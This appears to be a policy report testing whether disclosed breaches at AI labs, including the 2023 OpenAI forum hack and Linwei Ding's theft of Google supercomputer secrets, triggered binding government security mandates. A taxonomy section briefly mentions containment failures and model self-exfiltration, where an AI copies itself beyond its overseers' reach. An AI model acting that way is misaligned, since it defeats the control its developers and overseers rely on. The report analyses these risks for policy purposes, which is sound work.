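# Whether disclosed AI lab security breaches triggered government security mandates, 2023–2026

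## The prediction, the terms and the test

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. Writers on AI and national security therefore expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal them, and some expect the government to respond to a successful theft by taking over the labs' security.

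The idea has some support from other industries. Within weeks of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government imposed binding security rules on pipeline operators. AI companies also had security failures between 2023 and 2026, many of which became public. The question is whether any of these led to a binding rule.

### What the scenarios predict

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month fictional history of the next few years, gives the most detailed version of the prediction. In it, the leading American lab, OpenBrain, trains Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic research. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. Someone mentions nationalisation, but the President decides against major action and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's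 defence contract.

In *AI 2027*, China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's model. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4% of the weights from each, and finish in under two hours. Monitoring software flags an unusual transfer, and company leaders tell the White House. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, whose "first priority is to prevent further weight thefts."

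OpenBrain then closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. In May its defence contract requires everyone working on its models to have a security clearance within two months, and some rival labs face similar measures. In August the White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and has employees' communications wiretapped. Congress has no role, and a footnote in *AI 2027* dismisses both Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President to stop the company. The only legal instrument that the story ties to these security measures is OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense, which is reinforced by the company's wish to stay on good terms with the executive, the only branch of government that could stop it. The Defense Production Act, a federal law that gives the President powers over private industry,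 comes up only in a contingency plan for taking trailing companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain. A second scenario with the same fictional companies, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, repeats the pattern, but the White House puts its people into the security teams of three labs instead of one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had sent the company's board a memo about its weak security, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argues that American labs protect their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up does, and that only a government can supply the vetting, physical security and counter-intelligence needed against a determined state. He predicts that Washington will "eventually, inevitably" find the situation unbearable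 and "demand a security crackdown". He expects this to happen because of the technology's growing military importance, not because of any particular theft. He cites the arrest of a Google employee for stealing AI code only as evidence of how poor the defences are.

Both texts end with the state deeply involved in lab security, but they give different causes. If *AI 2027* is right about the cause, a rule should follow a breach and be recognisably about that breach. On Aschenbrenner's account, officials should impose rules when they grasp what the models can do, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027* by one of its authors, Dean (2025) has the government step in partly because of the Chinese theft and partly because AI capabilities have become so attractive.

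The record so far cannot refute either forecast. In *AI 2027*, the theft happens in 2027 and the stolen model automates much of a lab's research. Aschenbrenner says only that the crackdown will come as superintelligence approaches, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that his case for superintelligence being near rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Events since 2023 can test the mechanism on smaller cases. This is a limited test, because a government might ignore ten modest breaches and still react strongly to one enormous one.

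### Why weights matter more than most secrets

Thieves can also take a lab's source code, customer records, internal messages and research plans, but weights stand out because a thief can use them with little further work. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that possession of the file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The adversary can run and adapt the model without doing any research of its own, and can remove the developer's protections. In *AI 2027*, a small public model resists misuse as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers. The government fears what would happen if terrorists got the weights, because an outside evaluator has already retrained the model on biological weapons data and found it alarmingly helpful. A company also can't recall a copied file the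 way it can change a stolen password.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic insights, the techniques a lab uses to make its models better or cheaper, may be worth more than any single model's weights, because a rival can apply them to every later generation. However, the rival needs chips, data and engineers to do so, and a thief of weights needs much less of these. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the techniques were the more urgent worry, worth perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and that the weights of GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best-known model) would not have helped China much.

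Techniques are also far harder to guard than weights. Dean compares leaking about a kilobyte of key ideas with leaking about two terabytes of weights. He calls this a million-fold difference in bandwidth, though his figures give a ratio of about two billion. He estimates that around a thousand employees of a leading lab have broad access to those ideas and could probably write them down from memory. Weights are stored in a file on servers that the company can list. Weights are probably also easier to regulate, because an official can write a duty to protect a file and send an inspector to check, while it is much less obvious what a duty to protect a conversation would require.

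*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, set out the five security levels that are the standard measure of how well labs protect their weights. A summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. As Dean describes the levels, a lab at level 3 can hold off criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders with budgets of up to $1 million. Level 4 covers routine operations by state agencies with up to $10 million, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may spend $1 billion and employ a thousand people. OpenBrain has reached level 3 before Agent-2 is stolen. Dean thinks getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year even if the government treated it as a top priority, and security professionals polled at workshops mostly agreed that labs would need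 state help to reach level 5.

However, that is an argument for assistance, which a government can offer without imposing any obligation. It can lend a company its experts, share intelligence about attackers or pay for a secure building, while leaving the company free to refuse.

### Five kinds of event

News coverage tends to use "breach" for very different events. This report separates five kinds, because a rule that would have prevented one may be useless against another.

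| Kind of event | What happens | A duty that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Someone with no authorised access enters a company's systems and reads or takes information | Minimum defences; reporting of intrusions |
| Insider theft | An employee or contractor copies secrets that the job puts within reach | Vetting, narrower access, monitoring of staff |
| Loss of weights or access | The weights leave the company's control, or people without permission get to use a restricted model | A security standard for weights; controls on accounts |
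| Containment failure | A lab's own AI agent acts on outside systems without permission | Isolated test environments; reporting of escapes |
| Safeguard bypass | A user gets a released model to do what its protections should block | Testing of the protections before and after release |

A disclosed breach, strictly defined, is a loss of secrets, weights or control over access at an AI company that became public through the company, the press or a court. Outside intrusion, insider theft and loss of weights or access all meet that definition. A containment failure starts at the lab and harms someone else's systems. It still belongs in the inquiry because it exposes a weakness in the lab's security and gives a government an obvious reason to act. A safeguard bypass (often called a jailbreak) takes nothing from the lab. It is a separate category mainly to avoid counting a law about harmful chatbot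 answers as a response to stolen code.

An event can fit more than one of these categories. The theft in *AI 2027* involves a foreign state, an insider's credentials and the weights, and is best classified by the gravest loss, which is the weights. Dean also discusses self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. That would be both a containment failure and a loss of weights. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, fits best with misuse of access, because it copies some of the other model's abilities through the ordinary customer interface without taking the weights.

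### From a statement to an enforced rule

Governments do many things after a security failure, and most of them oblige the company to do nothing. The responses form a ladder:

1. A statement, in which an official or legislator expresses concern or asks the company for answers.
2. An investigation by an agency, a committee or a prosecutor.
3. A prosecution of whoever took the secrets.
4. A voluntary framework, meaning commitments or procedures that a company may decline without breaking the law.
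5. A proposed rule, such as a bill or a draft regulation.
6. A binding rule, with a penalty or other sanction behind it.
7. An enforced rule, which an authority has actually used against a company.

In this report, a security mandate is a legally binding duty on an AI developer to protect its systems or report security incidents, with a sanction for failure. Reporting duties qualify even though they don't directly protect systems, because a company that must report its security failures can no longer decide alone whether anyone else learns of them.

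Prosecuting a thief does not require the company that employed the thief to change its security, so it is not a mandate, though it is the response most easily mistaken for one. Government contracts are harder to classify. A security clause binds the company that signed it if the government can withhold money or cancel the contract for non-compliance, but it does not bind other labs. *AI 2027* predicts that the President will act through such a clause, so a search limited to statutes would miss the predicted action.

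The ladder ranks government responses by how binding they are. A government can skip steps, moving from a statement to a binding order within a week, or it may never go further than an investigation.

### Four tests for a trigger

Suppose a breach becomes public in March and a security law passes in October. The law may be a response to the breach, or the two may be unrelated. Four tests help tell these cases apart, and a breach counts as a trigger only if it passes all of them.

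The first requirement is that the rule must come after the disclosure. This is easy to check, except that officials sometimes learn of a breach before the public does. Where there is good evidence that they did, the test should use the date they learned of it instead of the date of public disclosure.

Attribution requires that the episode be mentioned in the text of the rule or by the people who made it, for example in a bill's findings, an agency's explanation or a sponsor's speech. This evidence can mislead, because legislators often cite the latest scandal to support a bill they already wanted, and they may omit from the text the episode that moved them to act. Attribution is therefore a reason to examine a case more closely, but it can't settle the case by itself.

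Fit is whether the rule addresses the weakness that the breach exposed. If an engineer steals trade secrets and the legislature then requires companies to publish test results, something other than the theft probably shaped the law.

Independence is the difficult condition to establish. It requires that the rule was not already under way and that nothing else prompted it. No document can show directly what would have happened without the breach, but earlier drafts, the dates bills were introduced, and signs of a competing cause, such as the release of a model with worrying abilities, can help. If Aschenbrenner is right about what moves governments, most breaches should fail this condition.

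The results combine into four verdicts:

| Verdict | Order | Attribution | Fit | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributed | Yes | Yes | At least one of fit and independence fails | See fit |
| Coincided | Yes | No | Yes | Any |
| No link | No mandate followed, or the mandate neither names the episode nor addresses the weakness | | | |

A breach "contributed" to a rule that had other origins if it sped the rule up or added support for it. A breach "coincided" with a rule if the rule came later and would have helped against the breach, but nobody involved in making the rule mentioned the breach.

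### The tests applied to *AI 2027*

The theft of Agent-2 shows what a positive case looks like. The first measure after the theft is to place military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team. Order is satisfied if we count from when the company tells the White House, since the story has no public announcement at that point. Attribution is clear because the new staff are there to prevent another theft of weights. The measure also fits the breach, because OpenBrain failed to protect its weights from a state, and the accompanying technical fix closes the kind of connection used to steal them.

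The episode meets the independence criterion, with a reservation. The President had considered stronger action days or weeks earlier and declined it, and the theft changes the policy. But he had also just tightened the defence contract, so security was already on his mind, and Dean attributes only part of the government's motive to the theft. *AI 2027* also never states the legal authority under which the White House puts its people inside a private company. If the defence contract supplies that authority, the measure counts as a mandate and the verdict is "triggered", though less clearly than the dramatic scene suggests.

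Other measures in the same story get different verdicts. The President added the contract requirements before the theft, so they have no link to it, however closely they match the danger. The security clearances in May are a case of "contributed". Dean names the theft among the reasons for tighter control of staff, but by then the officials in the story consider the weights well secured. They are worried about algorithmic secrets, and they have seen an early version of a much stronger model. One breach and three sets of security measures therefore yield three different verdicts, even in a story that explains everyone's motives, and real legislators seldom explain theirs.

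### What the public record leaves out

The tests cover only publicly disclosed breaches and rules, and there is reason to think both lists are incomplete. *AI 2027* assumes that Chinese intelligence will have compromised the leading lab for years before it takes the weights, occasionally stealing code undetected. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that all the American labs are already "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research every night. Andreessen's assumption may well be wrong, but a public list of breaches could not disprove it.

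Binding orders can also be secret. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) relays a podcast remark by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, about the Trump administration's move to classify AI testing procedures and centralise oversight within the intelligence community. This is one man's description, reported second-hand by a finance site, so it is weak evidence for any particular order. However, Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a national security memorandum under which the White House budget office co-leads policy on how agencies may use AI in classified and military systems. If an order were classified, a company could be under a strict security duty without outsiders ever seeing the text.

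"No link" therefore means no link in public documents. This limit matters most for cases like those in the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the company reports the theft to the White House, which sends in its own staff, and an outside researcher might well have found no record of either in those first weeks.

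## The 2023 OpenAI forum breach and the missing duty to report

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designs its AI. The public learned of the breach only on 4 July 2024, from a New York Times article. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it in full as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The breach is a useful first case because a frontier lab lost technical secrets to an outsider and then had to decide whom to tell.

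### What the intruder took

The intruder took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's newest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The code behind those systems was not exposed either, according to a photo caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), another printing of the same article. If Dean is right that a lab's key ideas could fit into about a kilobyte, a breach of researchers' discussions is still serious. How serious depends on what they had written, which is not publicly known.

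OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not disclose it publicly, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security.

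Most of this account rests on two people who spoke to the Times anonymously. The many articles that followed add little independent support. Dey and Timsina, for instance, summarised the Times for Reuters and got no immediate reply from OpenAI. The company did confirm the core of the story through a spokesperson, who said in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) that OpenAI had told its board and employees the year before and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue". The spokesperson did not say what the intruder read or how OpenAI concluded that no foreign government was involved. The missing explanation for that conclusion matters more, because OpenAI relied on it when deciding not to call the FBI. Working out who is behind an intrusion is hard, and the FBI can draw on intelligence that a private company doesn't have.

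### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

According to the Times, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

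Aschenbrenner gave a longer account in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, shortly before the Times article. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later "a major security incident" occurred, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. According to him, the leadership was unhappy about this, HR gave him an official warning, and someone in HR told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

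OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after removing a sensitive reference, and that this was normal practice at the company. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

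OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's security concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists, which would be more serious than what Aschenbrenner describes. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his account and notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. His memory of private conversations and OpenAI's short denial are not enough for an outsider to decide which account is right.

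Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the forum breach, and told the board about it, before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner belonged to the original superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in the summer of 2023. If both sides have their dates right, the incident that made him go to the board can't be the one that staff heard about in April. According to a footnote in the interview transcript, an earlier link there pointed to the wrong incident. So the Times may have treated two incidents as one, and OpenAI may have had a second serious incident in 2023 that the public knows almost nothing about.

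### Fifteen months of silence

About 15 months passed between the April meeting and the Times article. In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety and security from OpenAI and other leading companies, and an executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report how they protected those models. As far as anyone can tell, the people who wrote these measures did not know that a hacker had recently stolen technical secrets from one of the companies. Someone at OpenAI may have mentioned the breach informally to an official, but no source reports this.

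In *AI 2027*, the whole government response depends on the company's leaders telling the White House about the theft. OpenAI's leaders, whose loss was much smaller, did not tell the government. Officials can't respond to a breach they haven't heard of, so under the order test, no government action before 4 July 2024, when the breach became public, can count as a response. The delay probably also weakened whatever came later. By the time legislators read about the breach, OpenAI had long since fixed the flaw, and it would have been hard to argue for emergency rules.

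It is less clear that prompt notice would have changed much. The Times article found little evidence that AI at the time posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the paper that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else obtained her company's latest technology. If OpenAI had called the FBI in April 2023, the bureau might well have treated the case as ordinary trade secret theft. That would fit Aschenbrenner's view that governments respond more to AI's capabilities than to its theft.

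A duty to report would certainly have changed who judged whether the breach was a matter of national security. OpenAI's executives decided on their own that it was not, and they had an obvious interest in that answer. They may have been right, but nobody in government had the chance to check.

### Why no law required a report

No general federal law requires a company to report a breach of its systems to the authorities. The United States has narrower duties, each tied to a type of data, company or contract.

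Every state has a data-breach law to protect people whose personal data has leaked. These laws typically require a company to notify the people affected when someone obtains their names together with data such as social security numbers or bank details. A discussion of model design contains no such data, even if it is valuable to a rival. The executives' reason for staying quiet, that the intruder took no customer or partner information, follows roughly the same logic. OpenAI might have had to notify employees if they had posted their own identity numbers in the forum, but there is no sign that they did.

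The second duty comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Listed companies must disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those important to investors, on Form 8-K, which is used to report major events. They have four days from deciding that an incident is material, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The rule took effect in December 2023, months after the breach, and would not have applied to OpenAI anyway because OpenAI was a private company. Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI, is listed, but it has to report only incidents that are material to Microsoft. Because the rule is meant primarily to serve investors, even a listed lab could stay silent about stolen research if it judged that the loss would not matter to its shareholders.

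Defence contractors have a stricter duty to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, under a contract clause that also requires them to protect certain sensitive government information. In *AI 2027*, the President acts through this kind of contract requirement. But the clause covers a contractor's handling of defence information, so it probably would not have applied to a forum where employees discussed the company's own models, even if OpenAI had held such a contract in early 2023.

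The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) comes closest to filling the gap. Congress passed it in March 2022, a year before OpenAI told its staff about the breach. It instructs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, to require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. One security executive says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that existing laws of this kind are "either associated to publicly traded companies or sector-specific". CIRCIA would also let CISA issue subpoenas and take companies to court, so it would count as a security mandate for any AI developer it covered.

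However, companies don't have to report anything under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA is more than a year late. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It then missed its own target of May 2026, partly because a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding pushed public meetings planned for March and April back to June. It also missed its next target, September. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and that the review was still going on as of 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

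The draft rule would very likely cover a large AI lab. It applies to all but small businesses in 16 sectors, including information technology, and CISA estimates that it would reach about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). But industry has complained about that breadth, and CISA has asked for comments on changing or dropping the size test, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Without that test, a lab would have to meet one of the sector-specific criteria, and the final wording could leave some labs out.

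The incident would also have to count as "substantial". The National Law Review's list of qualifying effects includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, operational disruption and effects on safety. Theft of design secrets from an internal forum is a loss of confidentiality, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting it. Another could argue that nothing stopped working, no customer suffered and the intruder never reached the models, which is close to what OpenAI's executives concluded in 2023. Under the rule, the company would decide first whether to report, although it would risk a subpoena if it judged wrongly. Reports would go to CISA and not to the public, so officials could learn of a breach years before anyone else.

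For now, a private lab that suffered the same breach would not have to report it under CIRCIA. CISA introduced a more detailed incident form on 9 November 2026, but reporting is mandatory for federal civilian agencies and voluntary for everyone else. Some newer AI statutes contain their own incident-reporting duties.

### What officials did after July 2024

The clearest official response came on 22 July 2024, 18 days after the Times article, when five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked 12 numbered questions and set a deadline of 13 August. The letter cites the Times report on the hack twice (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). In question 5, the senators asked how OpenAI protects its models, research and other intellectual property from theft by foreign adversaries or others with bad intentions, and what further protections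 it plans. The footnote to that question cites only the Times report. In question 4, they asked whether employees have raised concerns about cybersecurity.

Most of the letter is about things other than the breach, such as computing power for safety research, agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company, and testing by outsiders. Only one of the five news reports in its opening footnote is about the breach. The Washington Post's account, carried by ITPro Today as *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), presents the letter as a reaction to employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. The senators would probably have written the letter even if the breach had not happened, though they might have left out question 5.

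Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes promises on computing power for safety research and on the non-disparagement agreements, and says Kwon pointed to the company's new safety and security committee. OpenAI had set up that committee in May, before the breach became public. Bloomberg's account does not mention any answer about how the company would prevent theft.

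On 17 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from former AI company insiders. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified that "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). The hearing kept legislators' attention on lab security but imposed no duty on any company.

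The letter does surprisingly well on the four tests. It came after the disclosure, it names the episode, and question 5 addresses the weakness the breach exposed. Its independence is doubtful overall but reasonably strong for question 5. But a letter asking for information is on the lowest rung of the ladder, and the senators did not threaten any penalty if OpenAI declined to answer.

The binding rules fail an earlier test. The SEC's rule was in force before the public knew of the breach, so it fails on order and there is no link. CIRCIA's final rule will pass on order if it takes effect in 2027. It would partly fit the weakness, since officials would learn of a breach but the rule wouldn't require better defences. It can't pass on independence, because Congress ordered the rule before OpenAI told even its own staff about the breach. Unless the final text cites the breach, the rule can be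 rated "coincided" at most.

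## Insider theft at Google and OpenAI, and what prosecution can require

The public learned of the 2023 forum breach from a newspaper, because OpenAI had not told the FBI. Federal prosecutors made two insider cases public. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied secrets about the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. A jury convicted him in January 2026, though a judge later threw out half the counts. Prosecutors also allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid a recording device in a conference room where executives meet. His lawyer disputes this.

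Prosecution is the third rung of the ladder of government responses. It can be fast and severe, but its penalties fall on the employee.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about those data centres. He uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

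Prosecutors sorted the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs itself, and the machines and software built around it. Two cover Google's systems for connecting thousands of GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two cover a SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

None of the seven categories includes model weights, so someone with Ding's documents would still have to obtain chips, build a data centre and train a model. The documents could make that work much faster. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyer replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

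### How the copying escaped notice

Google ran a data-loss-prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers into and out of a company's network. Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection but don't explain why. Most likely, the monitoring software didn't recognize the PDFs as Google documents.

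Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The offer was worth about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

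Google first caught Ding when he uploaded more documents to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

Google discovered those uploads only on 29 December, when it searched Ding's network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The uploads spanned a year, and the first was more than 19 months old. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He had already signed the deletion statement by then. Google might have prevented that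 download if it had searched the older logs when it first questioned him.

Investigators also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. Google had an alert for mismatches between where an employee logged in and where the employee's badge opened a door. Prosecutors do not mention whether the alert went off. It may not have if Ding stayed off the network on those days.

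The indictment lists many safeguards that Google had, including two-factor authentication, activity logs, staff training, restricted access to sensitive files and limits on network access from China. A basic legal standard would probably have required similar safeguards, so Google could have complied and still lost the documents. A rule that addressed this theft would have had to go further, for example by requiring a company to review an employee's past transfers as soon as it detects an unauthorized one.

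### How many files

Published counts range from 105 documents to 14,000 pages. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first alleged the theft of more than 500 confidential files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in the later indictment. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, at a hearing after the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages.

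The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict mentions only "more than two thousand pages". Bloomberg Government reports that the government treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The figures are consistent if Ding uploaded 1,255 documents in all and those 105 make up the 2,000 or so pages. No source states this outright, but the average would be about 19 pages per document, which is plausible. Some later news reports still give the figure of 500 because it was in the first indictment.

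### Two offences with different requirements

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 for theft of trade secrets. A superseding indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Both are offences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
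| What the defendant must have had in mind | An intention to bring about that benefit, and the knowledge and intention that the owner would suffer harm | An intention to benefit a foreign government, or the knowledge that the theft would do so |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Outcome for Ding | Jury convicted on seven counts, which the judge upheld | Jury convicted on seven counts, which the judge overturned |

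Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the espionage charge against Ding did not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to show only what Ding intended or knew. Ding's lawyers had argued before the trial that the charge required a spy working for a government.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's head of national security, said the conviction exposed "a calculated breach of trust". Neither official called for companies to do anything differently.

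In June, Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed deciding whether Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he ruled for Ding on that question and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

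The indictment's espionage counts cover June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but the three documents that prosecutors listed as proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state all date from November and December 2023. They are a presentation citing Chinese AI policy, an application to a government talent programme, and a memo about selling services to state bodies. Chhabria did not think a jury could infer what Ding intended in April from what he did later that year. The government replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start.

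Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by arguing that Ding committed a second theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer, but Chhabria said they had not put that argument to the jury. A differently argued case on the same facts might therefore have survived, which makes the ruling narrower than headlines about a collapsed spy case suggest. Adams and Brown, two lawyers writing in a legal newspaper, also cite Ding's incompetence as a reason the proof failed (Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

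### The sentence

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The headline of Suresh (2026), *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’ On Sharing AI Trade Secrets*, had already announced a sentence in March 2026, but the article describes only the conviction.

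Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

The usual sentencing range for the remaining counts was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors wanted 70 months, if the Vietnamese news report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* (Soha) is right.

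For comparison, Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His case predates 2023 and did not involve a frontier lab's models, but it shows that Ding's punishment was light even for ordinary trade-secret theft.

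The government has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed his own conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Neither appeal could impose a security duty on Google. At most, the courts could change Ding's punishment or order a new trial.

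### Why a conviction does not bind the employer

A criminal court can imprison a defendant, fine him, supervise him after his release and make him give up the proceeds of his crime. Prosecutors charged Ding, not Google, so Chhabria had no occasion to order the company to change its monitoring software or narrow its employees' access.

The law comes closest to requiring security in its definition of a trade secret, which covers information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers based much of their defence on this condition. They told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work involved them. Both accounts could be true, because Ding took many documents that prosecutors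 did not claim as trade secrets.

If the defence had won that argument, Ding would have gone free and Google would have faced no penalty. Reasonable measures are therefore a condition of the law's protection. A company that neglects them risks seeing a thief go unpunished, which is a weak incentive to improve. The standard also can't be very demanding, because the jury convicted even though Google had missed nearly a year of copying.

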